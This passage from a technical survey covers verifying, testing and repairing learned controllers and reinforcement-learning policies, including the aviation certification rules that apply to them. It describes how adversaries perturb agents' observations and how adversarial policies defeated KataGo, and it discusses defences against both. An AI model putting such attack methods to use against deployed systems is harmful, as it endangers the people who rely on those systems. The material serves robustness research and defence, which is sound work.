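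Sometimes the model is itself a network trained on recorded motion, as in Shen and Chou's experiments with a robot that pushes a T-shaped block. Their guarantees hold for the learned model. To extend the guarantees to the real robot, Shen and Chou suggest adding bounds on the model's error, for example from conformal prediction. This method uses the model's errors on data kept out of training to set a bound that should cover a chosen share of future errors. The bound holds only with a certain probability, and only while the robot keeps behaving as it did during data collection.

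## Can training make a policy robust, with or without a certificate?

The closed-loop proofs described so far need equations for the machine and get much harder as the number of state variables grows. Robust reinforcement learning needs only a simulator. It trains a policy while an adversary interferes, so the policy learns to handle bad cases as well as common ones. Most of these methods make a policy harder to attack but prove nothing about it. A few also give a certificate, usually against one narrow kind of attack.

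### The max-min objective

Let J(π, ν) be the expected total reward of a policy π when an adversary ν interferes. Ordinary training maximises the reward without an adversary. Robust training aims for

max_π min_ν J(π, ν),

which means finding the policy that earns the most against its own worst adversary.

What training achieves depends on what the adversary can do. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies an adversary that can change only what the agent observes. When the true state is s, the adversary shows the agent some ŝ from a permitted set B(s), such as every reading within a sensor's margin of error. The agent acts on ŝ, but the world continues from s. A car misled about its position can hit a wall by making a turn that would have been right at the position it observed.

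Under such an adversary, there may be no policy that is best in every state. Suppose action a earns a point in one state and action b earns a point in another, and the adversary can make each state look like the other. A policy that picks the best action for the state it observes earns nothing. Always choosing a earns a point in the first state and nothing in the second, and always choosing b does the reverse. Tossing a coin earns half a point on average in both. Zhang and colleagues proved the general result with a similar example. The max-min objective still has a solution here because it averages over starting states, but the solution depends on how common each one is.

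For a fixed policy, the strongest adversary does exist, and reinforcement learning can search for it. The adversary faces an ordinary decision problem: it observes s, its action is the choice of ŝ, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. The agent's value under the strongest adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[r + γV(s′)],

where the agent draws its action from π(·|ŝ), r is the reward and s′ is the next state. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count less. Zhang and colleagues proved that anyone can start from a guess for V, apply the right-hand side repeatedly and approach the true values, because each repetition shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. With too many states for a table, a network has to learn the adversary instead. It may miss the strongest one, so the damage it causes is only a lower bound on the worst case.

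### Penalising changes of action

One defence trains the policy to act almost the same on every observation in B(s). Zhang and colleagues proved that the strongest adversary can lower the value of any state by at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R × D,

where R is the largest reward in a single step and D is the largest change in action probabilities that a permitted observation can cause. This bound is very loose. For γ = 0.99 it is about 19,800 × R × D, but no adversary could ever take away more than 200R, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 1%. Its main use is to justify a penalty. During training, a search looks for the observation in B(s) that changes the action most, and the loss grows with the size of that change.

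Penalizing changes in a policy's actions is not always enough to make it robust. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. In fog, the wide bridge may be the better choice. The agent does not learn this from the penalty, which does not account for the later consequences of a small mistake.

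### Training beside a learned adversary

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) takes later consequences into account by alternately training an adversary against the frozen policy and the policy against the frozen adversary. According to Nakanishi and colleagues, this takes roughly twice as many simulator steps.

Simpler attempts had done poorly. In one early experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, training on attacked images of Pong raised the score under attack from −21, the lowest possible, to only −5, out of a possible +21. Retraining against an adversarial opponent has had mixed results. It removed one kind of weakness when Gleave and colleagues retrained a victim and attacked it again, because the new adversary had to trip the victim up instead of confusing it.

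Alternating training can also cycle, like the rock-paper-scissors players described earlier. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) show this in *PATROL* for matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Each player keeps switching in response to the other, and neither learns the safe policy of choosing each side half the time.

### Training against a population

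Training against a population of opponents can stop the cycling because the victim keeps training against earlier attacks. In one common method, Policy Space Response Oracles, each side keeps a list of policies. The method plays the listed policies against each other, finds the mixture of each side's policies that is hardest to exploit, and adds a new policy to each list, trained against the other side's mixture. In matching pennies, both lists soon contain heads and tails, and the safe mixture is half of each. In a larger game, the mixture is safe against the listed opponents but may still lose to one that training has not found.

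Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, avoid keeping a list by letting the attacker learn much faster than the victim, so the victim always trains against something close to its current worst-case opponent. They report a proof that this process converges to the most robust victim policy. In Kuhn poker, a tiny card game, and in simulated sumo wrestling, the method was more stable than self-play and produced victims that were harder to exploit.

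### Reward, robustness and cost

Nakanishi and colleagues compared defences on simulated walking and running robots. Most build on PPO or SAC, two standard training algorithms. PPO learns only from fresh experience, while SAC reuses old experience and so needs fewer simulator steps.

Their own method, VALT, chooses attacks using the agent's estimates of future reward instead of training a separate adversary. The adversary's gain is the agent's loss, so these estimates already indicate which observations would hurt the agent most. In state s, VALT-SOFT shows the agent an observation ŝ with probability proportional to exp(−V(s, ŝ)/α), where V(s, ŝ) is the expected future reward when the agent is in s but sees ŝ. A smaller α concentrates the attacks on the worst observations. VALT-EPS mixes random observations with the worst one that a gradient search finds.

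The table covers two of the four robots, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a four-legged one called Ant. The adversary could shift each reading by up to 0.15. "Attacked" is the lowest average reward under any of eight kinds of disturbance, including random noise and learned adversaries. Steps are in millions.

| Training | HalfCheetah: steps | Normal | Attacked | Ant: steps | Normal | Attacked |
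|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 5 | 5,917 | −128 | 10 | 5,628 | −404 |
| PPO, penalty | 5 | 5,613 | 2,839 | 10 | 5,543 | 3,196 |
| PPO, learned adversary and penalty | 10 | 5,082 | 3,504 | 20 | 5,433 | 2,408 |
| SAC, no defence | 1 | 10,985 | −51 | 3 | 6,583 | −1,953 |
| SAC, penalty | 1 | 6,350 | 2,026 | 3 | 6,790 | 68 |
| VALT-EPS with penalty | 1 | 6,027 | 4,647 | 3 | 6,332 | 1,487 |
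| VALT-SOFT with penalty | 1 | 5,881 | 3,584 | 3 | 6,719 | 2,757 |

Every defence in the table raised the score under attack. WocaR-PPO, another defence that Nakanishi and colleagues tested, did not always help. On Ant it scored −637 under attack, worse than PPO with no defence. The defences also reduced normal reward by different amounts. On HalfCheetah, the defended SAC policies in the table gave up more than 40% of it, while on Ant they gave up almost none. No method was best overall. VALT-EPS did best under attack on HalfCheetah, but on Ant the older combination of PPO and a penalty had the highest score, with over three times as many steps as VALT. On Walker2d, another robot, SAC with a penalty scored 5,180 under attack and VALT-SOFT scored 4,981. Each score is an average over only 20 episodes, and some vary widely, so small differences may be chance.

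Steps measure simulator use, not computing time. During training, VALT-EPS runs a gradient search that Nakanishi and colleagues describe as computationally demanding, and the step count does not include it.

The attacked scores are also only as reliable as the attacks. On Ant, the SAC policy with a penalty earned 6,117 under random noise and 3,351 against one learned adversary, but only 68 against another. Someone who had tried only the first two would have thought the policy fairly robust. A ninth attack might likewise lower any score in the table.

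### Partners that sabotage the game

Adversarial training has a different problem when the players are supposed to cooperate. Suppose two partners each get a point if they both choose left or both choose right, and nothing otherwise. One of them can also quit, in which case both lose a point. If that player is an adversary trained to lower its partner's score, it will always quit. The partner then loses a point whatever it does, so it learns nothing.

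*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage. It allows only rational adversaries, whose policy must be the best choice with at least one possible partner. This rules out quitting, which is never the best choice, but allows choosing right, which is best with a partner who also chooses right. Against an adversary limited to left and right, the victim's safest policy is to toss a coin, which earns half a point on average.

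To enforce this rule, Lauffer and colleagues give the adversary a training partner, the manipulator. The adversary learns only to score well with the manipulator. The manipulator adjusts its play so that what the adversary learns works badly with the victim. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

In Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, this method found an adversarial partner that cut a policy's score from 240 to 4.6. Ordinary adversaries just obstruct the other cook, but this one moved anticlockwise when the policy relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise.

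In a coin-collecting game, a policy trained by self-play earned 0.98 with its usual partner but only 0.16 against the more damaging of two rational attacks. The best policy trained with rational adversaries earned at least 0.84 against both, while a policy trained with ordinary adversarial training earned nothing.

The rule makes no difference in a zero-sum game, where harming the opponent is rational anyway. In a cooperative game, it prepares a policy for competent partners with unfamiliar habits, but not for malicious or broken ones.

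### A certificate for one decision

None of these training methods limits the damage a better attack could do, but randomised smoothing does for attacks on observations. Unlike the certified training of image classifiers described earlier, it needs no bounds on the network's layers, so it works for networks of any size.

Before each decision, the agent makes many copies of its observation and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in them. It then takes the action the policy chooses most often for these copies. Suppose the actions are left and right, and the policy chooses left on a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half.

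An attacker who shifts the observation by a distance r shifts the whole cloud of copies. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the share drops most if the policy switches from left to right at a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. A share p of the cloud lies on the left side, so the boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from the original observation. After the shift, the share for left is at least

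Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This stays above half as long as r is less than

radius = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.32.

The distance r is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the Atari attacks described earlier, changing each of 28,224 pixel values by 0.001 gives r = 0.168, so this certificate would cover the attack. It would not cover changes of 0.002, which give r = 0.336. The agent also has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds only at a chosen confidence level. A policy that performs well on clean images may do badly with this much noise unless it has trained with similar noise.

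### From one decision to an episode

Certificates for single decisions don't automatically certify the whole run. Suppose smoothing certifies 999 of the 1,000 decisions in a run. If the attacker changes the one uncertified action, the agent may enter states that the original run never visited, where the other certificates don't apply. Even if all 1,000 decisions have certificates, any of those certificates may be wrong. With 99.9% confidence in each and independent errors, the chance that all are right could be as low as 37%.

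One remedy is to follow every action the attacker could force and take the lowest total reward on any branch. *CROP* (Fan Wu, Linyi Li and colleagues, 2022) uses such a search, but the number of branches can grow exponentially with episode length.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat the whole episode as one noisy experiment. The agent adds fresh noise to every observation. The attacker has a total budget B, and the squared sizes of its changes over the episode may add up to at most B². If the agent reaches a given score with probability p when nobody attacks, it still does so under attack with probability at least

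Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

This is the single-decision formula with B in place of r. The attacker can plan each change after seeing the effects of earlier noise, which the original argument does not allow for. Kumar and colleagues proved that the bound still holds, roughly because fresh noise is independent of everything the attacker has seen.

For p = 0.95 and B = σ = 0.25, the guaranteed probability is 74%. Applying the formula to every possible score also gives a lower bound on the expected score. For example, if scores are non-negative whole numbers, the expected score is the probability of scoring at least 1 point, plus the probability of scoring at least 2, and so on.

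The total budget is a serious restriction in long episodes. A change of size 0.05 at each of 1,000 steps requires a budget of 1.58. With the same p and σ, the guaranteed probability falls to about one in a million. A sensor with a small constant error could use up the budget in the same way.

### What PATROL proves

Guo and colleagues describe PATROL as the first provable defence against adversarial policies. It trains towards a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. By a standard argument, an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game has zero exploitability, so no opponent can push its expected result below a fixed value. That value may be low, and Guo and colleagues do not promise any particular win rate. In the robot race from Gleave and colleagues' experiments, one of PATROL's two policies won only 24% of its games against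 the other.

Reaching an equilibrium is the hard part. PATROL trains K policies for each side, each against the strongest opponent in the other side's population. Its convergence theorem assumes that players move simultaneously, that the value function is smooth, and that the learning rate stays within limits that depend on the gradients at each step. It also assumes that K is large enough for the population to contain the strongest possible opponent. This last condition assumes that most of the problem is already solved, since anyone with such a population could measure a policy's exploitability.

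The experiments did not establish these conditions. Guo and colleagues used K = 2 and learning rates chosen in advance.

The proof also appears to have a gap. It is meant to cover value functions with several peaks, where a policy can be better than all similar policies without being the best overall. But one step uses the slope of the value function at the current policy to bound how much better the equilibrium policy could be. This bound is valid for a concave function, which has no separate lower peaks. At the top of a lower peak, the slope is zero, so the step would wrongly imply that no better policy exists.

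One of Guo and colleagues' own test games shows why this matters. Player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both between −50 and 50, and player 2 receives

x³ − 9x² − 2x³y².

Guo and colleagues report that PATROL finds the equilibrium, which they give as x = 6 and y = 0. Player 2 loses 108 there, but loses 147,500 if player 1 switches to x = −50. Unless the printed range of x is a mistake, PATROL's policy for player 2 is safe only against opponents close to the one it trained with.

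In most of six more complex games, two existing attacks still won less often against PATROL's policies than against those from self-play, though there was no clear difference in sumo with four-legged robots. Training took about 1.8 times as long. These results cover only those two attacks and do not certify a worst case. The theorem also does not cover third parties, and Peng and colleagues report that existing defences did not stop attacks by their neutral agents.

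### Why these certificates do not cover Go

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes attacks in which KataGo always received the correct position. A smoothing certificate could therefore have been valid throughout a game that KataGo lost.

Treating a new stone as a change to the input would not help. In a typical encoding, a stone changes at least one input value from 0 to 1, so the distance is at least 1, about three times the radius in the example above. More importantly, a certificate that the program plays the same move with or without the stone would often be undesirable, because a good reply depends on where the opponent has played.

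Liu and colleagues bound the damage from an attacker with partial control of the opponent. At each step, the attacker chooses the opponent's action with probability ε, and otherwise the opponent plays as usual. With rewards between 0 and 1, the attacker can change the victim's value by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². The value cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so for γ = 0.99 the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.5%, whereas an opponent in Go chooses all of its moves (ε = 1).

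PATROL covers opponents who have full control, but Guo and colleagues state that its guarantee does not hold for turn-based games such as Go. A theorem extended to those games would still depend on the condition on the population, and nobody can compute the strongest opponent for a Go program.

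## How much can testing show about rare failures?

Few learned controllers have a certificate that covers their whole task, so most of the evidence for their safety comes from tests. Tests can show how often a system fails under the conditions tested, but the rarer the failures, the more tests this takes. Researchers have therefore developed methods that find failures sooner than random testing, and some of these methods also estimate the failure rate.

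### What a clean record shows

Suppose each trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn),

which drops to 5% when pn is about 3. After n clean trials, a tester can therefore give 3/n as a 95% upper limit on p. A system with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such campaigns.

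Under aviation guidance for large aeroplanes, each kind of catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone takes three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years for one machine. A thousand machines running continuously would need 340 years. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the network would restart the count, because the new network is a different function.

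The limit also assumes that operation resembles the tests. If a controller fails only in icy conditions, and ice accounts for 1% of test hours but 10% of operating hours, the failure rate in operation is ten times the measured rate. The assumption fails completely against an opponent who searches for failures, as KataGo's adversaries did.

### Fuzzing a policy

Fuzzing, a technique from software testing, makes small changes to earlier test inputs and keeps the results that look promising. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, adapted it to policies that make a sequence of decisions. Here a test input is a starting situation, such as the positions and speeds of the vehicles around a self-driving car. The fuzzer repeats four steps:

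1. It picks a situation from a stored pool, favouring those where a small change alters the policy's total reward a lot.
2. It changes the situation slightly and runs the policy from there.
3. If the policy crashes, it records a failure.
4. Otherwise, it adds the new situation to the pool if the policy earned less reward than before, or if the run passed through unfamiliar states.

The fuzzer measures familiarity by fitting Gaussian mixture models, which are sums of bell-shaped distributions, to the states it has already encountered. It counts a run as new if these models give it a low probability.

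In twelve hours, Pang and colleagues found more than 80 failures in each policy they tested, including policies for driving and aircraft collision avoidance. But the models of familiarity seem to have contributed little. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) repeated the comparison between the full fuzzer and a version without these models, and in most cases the simpler version found more faults. One possible reason is that unfamiliar states are not always dangerous, so a search for novelty can spend time on harmless ones.

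The eighty failures found in twelve hours also don't give a failure rate, because the fuzzer selects situations that look bad for the policy, regardless of how often they would occur in operation.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing takes likelihood into account by looking for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was still developing it. The search controls the chance events in a flight simulator, including sensor errors and pilots' reactions. It uses reinforcement learning to maximise

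log P(e₁) + log P(e₂) + … + log P(e_T),

where P(e_t) is the probability of the event at step t. A run that ends without a failure gets an infinite penalty, so the search prefers any failure to none and a likely failure to an unlikely one.

Suppose gusts follow a bell curve, so that a gust of z standard deviations adds −z²/2 to the sum. One gust of 4 standard deviations adds −8, while eight gusts of 1 standard deviation in the same direction add −4 in total. If both sequences cause a collision, the search ranks the eight smaller gusts higher because they are e⁴, or about 55, times as likely.

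The aircraft tests simulated two or three aircraft and counted a near mid-air collision as a failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines this as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Because the simulator was too complicated to control every event directly, the testers controlled only the seeds of its random number generators. They also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side. This comparison can find encounters where only the new system fails, even if it is safer overall.

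*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to a simulated car. The failures that deep reinforcement learning found were more likely than those a tree search found, and it found them more efficiently. So the "most likely failure" a search reports is only the most likely one it has found.

Even finding the most likely failure would not give the total failure rate. That failure might have a probability of 10⁻¹², while a million others with a probability of 10⁻¹³ each add up to 10⁻⁷.

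### Falsification

A crash is a yes-or-no event, so a search that has not yet caused one gets little guidance. Optimisation-based falsification instead uses a margin that is positive when a run satisfies the specification and negative when it does not. An optimiser then searches for a run with a negative margin. Engineers often write the specification in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. The margin for a condition that must "always" hold is its smallest margin over time, and for one that must "eventually" hold it is the largest.

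The one-variable control loop from earlier, with growth of 20% a step and gusts of up to 0.5 in either direction, shows how this works. It starts at x = 3, and the specification requires |x| to be at most 5 after nine steps, so the margin is 5 − |x₉|.

Without gusts, x falls almost to 0 and the margin is about 5. Raising any of the nine gusts raises x₉, so an optimiser that follows the slope pushes them all to 0.5. The state then reaches 5.08, which violates the specification. If the gusts were random, with every strength equally likely, a violation would occur about once in 2 × 10¹⁸ runs.

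The same optimiser can miss the violation. If it starts from gusts that push downwards, x₉ is slightly negative, and pushing down harder reduces the margin fastest. With every gust at −0.5, x₉ is −0.625 and the margin is 4.375. No small change reduces the margin further, so the optimiser stops without finding a violation. Restarting from many points makes such a miss less likely.

### From failures to a failure rate

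Importance sampling deliberately tests dangerous cases more often, then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in operation and q(x) its probability in the tests. The estimated failure rate from n tests is

(1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A situation that the tests include a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as q is above zero wherever failures can occur.

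The controller in the first section fails in one state out of a million. Estimating that rate to within about 10% takes around 100 failures, and random testing would need about 100 million tests to produce them. If the failures all lie in a known region that holds a thousandth of the states, testing only inside that region would need about 100,000 tests.

In practice, nobody knows the region in advance. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict f(x), the probability that the agent fails from situation x. A good agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained the network on failures of related, less robust agents, including failures already recorded during training. This predictor produced the humanoid result described in the first section.

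The same predictor can guide the estimate. If the predictor were perfect, the estimate would vary least when q is proportional to p(x)√f(x). A situation where the agent always fails would then get ten times the extra weight of one where it fails 1% of the time, rather than a hundred times. On the humanoid and a simulated driving task, Uesato and colleagues estimated failure rates in minutes to hours instead of days.

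The method works well if strong agents fail in much the same situations as weak ones, only less often. If the finished agent has a new kind of failure, the predictor may steer the tests away from it. Suppose such failures occur once in a million cases in operation but only once in a billion tests. A campaign of 10,000 tests would almost certainly miss them. About one campaign in 100,000 would include one, and its estimate of the failure rate would jump to 10%. The estimates would be correct on average, but nearly every campaign would underestimate the rate.

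A later survey of black-box testing, by Corso and colleagues (2020), covers this method and several others for estimating rare failures. One is multilevel splitting, which approaches a rare event in stages. For two aircraft, the stages could be smaller and smaller distances between them. Simulations that reach one stage become the starting points for the next. If a failure with probability 10⁻⁹ is split into nine stages, each with a 1/10 chance of being reached from the one before, then 1,000 runs per stage estimate its probability with an error of about 28% in the ideal case. Random testing would need about 12 billion runs for the same precision. The saving depends on the stages leading towards the failure, so the method helps little with sudden failures that have no warning signs.

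### Do coverage scores predict faults?

Software testers also measure how much of a program their tests have run, since a test cannot reveal an error in a line it never runs. Researchers applied this idea to neural networks as neuron coverage. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines a unit as covered if at least one input in the test set activates it.

Covering every unit is easy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly every unit. In the absolute-value network, testing x = 0.1 and x = −0.1 covers both units but misses that the output exceeds a limit of 0.5 at x = 1. Ordinary code coverage is even less informative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100%, because every input exercises the whole network to some degree.

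Later criteria are stricter. One divides each unit's range of values into sections and requires a test in each. With ten sections per unit, the absolute-value network would need a test above 0.9, which would expose the violation. But these criteria still count each unit separately, so tests can meet them and still miss a fault that requires a particular combination of values across units.

There is only weak evidence that test sets with higher coverage find more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found that a test set's coverage was not a good indicator of how many faults it revealed. One coverage criterion, which rewards inputs that look unlike the training data, had no significant correlation with faults for any network or dataset tested. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached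 a similar conclusion.

One paper, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), does report a coverage criterion that correlates with a test set's ability to reveal faults. The criterion is based on how the values of a whole layer vary together. The study of test diversity did not include it, so that study's negative result does not settle whether coverage can predict fault detection. Even a good correlation would only help testers choose between test sets, because it puts no limit on the failures that remain.

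### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does give a numerical limit, and it works for any network. Suppose a camera system estimates an aircraft's position, and engineers have measured its error on n images kept out of training. To get a bound that the next error should respect with probability 1 − α, they sort the n errors and take the one with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 images and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest error. The reasoning is short. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 95 with a probability of at least 95%.

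The argument requires exchangeability, which means shuffling the old and new images would not change the probability of the data. Successive frames from one flight are not exchangeable with frames from other flights, because neighbouring frames resemble each other. Engineers can treat each flight as a single data point and use its largest error, but they need many flights to do this. Exchangeability also fails if an opponent chooses the next image, and it may fail if a change to the controller takes the aircraft to different places.

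The probability is also an average over all conditions. If 4% of images show rain, a bound that holds for 99% of dry images and no wet ones still holds for 95% of all images. As with a clean test record, very small failure probabilities are impractical to establish. The rank k must not exceed n, so α = 10⁻⁹ requires about a billion exchangeable measurements.

### What aviation authorities ask for

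Aviation standards for conventional software set rules for how it is developed and checked instead of relying on failure counts. They assign each component a level from A to E according to how serious an error could be, with A for catastrophic consequences, and the rules are stricter for the more serious levels. Developers have to trace the code to written requirements, but Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that nobody can do this for the individual weights of a trained network.

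The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed guidance on "learning assurance" to fill this gap. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, applicants must document the data and training, test the network on independent data that reflect its operating conditions, and show that it tolerates small disturbances. They must also give a numerical bound on how well the network's performance carries over to new data. Like the 3/n rule, such a statistical bound depends on the new data resembling the old. EASA's initial policy accepts only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and excludes levels A and B.

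This guidance is not yet regulation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07 (EASA, 2026). According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reports that the first proposal leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA's newest guidance covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human supervision, but it was released in June 2026 only as a proposal, with comments due by 12 August.

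Mathematical proof can also be used in this scheme. In April 2023, EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published a report on formal methods, which include network verification. They applied these methods to a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, for use in maintenance on the ground. EASA says that formal methods can help check stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development to handle larger problems. The report doesn't recommend a particular tool or require the use of any.

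*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023) checks a network that predicts equipment life for stability and monotonicity. Stability means that a small change in the input should not change the estimate much. Monotonicity means that the estimate should move in only one direction as a given input rises, so that more wear never lengthens the predicted life. To make the checks feasible, the paper reduces these global properties to a representative set of cases, so the strength of the evidence depends partly on which cases were chosen.

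The standards body SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot in April 2025 and still gave June 2026 as the publication date. As of October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

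The first issue will cover only networks trained by supervised learning that do not change in operation, and only up to level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not yet agreed on levels A and B, and that the FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on the development process rather than on evaluating the finished network. The FAA has so far worked case by case, and agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. That function is at level D, and the pilot makes the decision.

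A network that imitates the ACAS Xu table could meet the restriction to supervised learning, but a collision-avoidance function would probably need a level above C. The first issue of the standard does not cover policies trained by reinforcement learning at any level. EUROCAE plans to analyze separately what the standard would need for such policies, with a target date of June 2027.

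## Can a fault be repaired or contained with a guarantee?

Retraining KataGo on ring positions made it lose less often, but nobody could prove the fault was gone. For some networks, engineers can prove that a repair works, at least for a chosen set of inputs. They can also leave the network unchanged and add a component that overrides its dangerous actions.

### Repair as a linear problem

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, look for the smallest change to one layer's weights that makes a network meet a specification on chosen inputs. The absolute-value network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows the idea with a single weight. Suppose a new specification requires y ≤ 0.8 for every x from 0 to 1, which the network violates above x = 0.8. Let the weight from the first unit to the output change from 1 to 1 + Δ. For x from 0 to 1, the output is then

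y = (1 + Δ)x.

A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so only x = 0 and x = 1 need checking. At x = 0 the output is 0 for any Δ. At x = 1 the requirement is 1 + Δ ≤ 0.8, so the smallest repair is Δ = −0.2.

The repair provably works for every x from 0 to 1. But it also lowers the output at x = 5 from 5 to 4, which may be a new fault, and the output at x = −1 is still 1.

Each requirement is still a linear inequality when there are more weights and more points to check, so a linear-program solver finds the smallest total change to that layer that meets every requirement, or proves that no such change exists.

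Earlier layers are harder to repair because changing their weights also moves the points where units switch on. The unit ReLU(x − 1) switches on at x = 1. Doubling the weight on x doubles the slope but also moves the switching point to x = 0.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by keeping two copies of the network. The original copy determines which units are on, and the edited copy computes the values. If only one layer is edited, the output then depends linearly on that layer's weights.

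The result is no longer an ordinary ReLU network, and its output can jump. In the example, the edited unit outputs 0 just below x = 1 and about 1 just above it. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that keeps the original architecture.

### What a repair covers and what it costs

Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an ACAS Xu prototype network that broke a rule allowing only two of the five advisories in a certain region of its input space. Their method has to list every linear piece of the network in the region under repair, which was feasible for a network of this size only in one or two dimensions. The region has five dimensions, so they repaired ten two-dimensional slices of it in 21 seconds.

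On those slices, the repaired network provably obeys the rule. The repair also fixed all but 290 of 5,466 counterexamples from outside the slices, so the network still breaks the rule elsewhere in the region. The repair caused no errors on 5,466 test points that had been correct before, while ordinary retraining on sampled points caused errors on 650 of them.

*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) presents a method that can repair a network over whole regions of inputs. The method bounds the network's output much as a verifier does, but writes the bounds as linear formulas in the new weights. A linear program then finds the smallest weight change that brings the bounds within the specification.

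On networks from the 2022 verification competition, the method repaired all 423 cases in which a network violated a single property, each within 45 seconds. When a network had to satisfy all its properties at once, the method succeeded in 62 of 66 cases. A repair may still exist for the other four, because the method's bounds are looser than the true range of outputs. The competition supplies no data for measuring how the repairs changed the networks' other behavior.

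Tao and Thakur measured the side effects on image classifiers. They took 50 foggy images that each network mislabelled and required the correct label for every version of those images with each pixel changed by at most 0.5/255 for CIFAR-10 or 1/255 for TinyImageNet. The last column counts correct labels for versions of the same images with other amounts of fog.

| Images | Parameters | Repaired | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Other fog levels |
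|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17.2 million | 50 of 50 | 79.24% → 75.25% | 75.77% → 71.45% | 189 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 51.9 million | 50 of 50 | 28.85% → 28.16% | 20.46% → 16.80% | 149 of 200 |

Repairing the network's errors on 50 CIFAR-10 images made it mislabel about 400 more of every 10,000 ordinary images. That may be worthwhile if the 50 faults are dangerous and the new errors are not, but the proof gives no information about the new errors.

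Repair can also alternate with verification. The verifier finds a counterexample, the repair fixes it, and the two steps repeat until the verifier proves the property. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) reports 34 successful repairs of ACAS Xu networks with this method. In the median case, the repaired network gave the same advisory as the original on 99.5% of a large grid of inputs. Some of the changes in the other 0.5% were necessary, and the rest were unintended.

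Repair methods need checking too. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) presents a method that adds a small patch network acting only near the fault, but Tao and Thakur cite a later finding that the method is neither sound nor complete. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that repair tools search over continuous weights and then round them. Rounding can undo a repair that only just meets its specification, so a verifier should check the rounded network.

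### When the last action is too late

In a closed loop, changing the output just before a failure may not help. Suppose the system from earlier, with next x = 1.2x + u and u limited to between −1 and 1, crashes when |x| exceeds 6. From x = 5.5, even the strongest push towards 0 at every step gives 5.6, 5.72, 5.86 and then 6.04. The states from which failure is unavoidable are called the losing set. Here it contains every state with |x| above 5, so the controller has to act before |x| passes 5.

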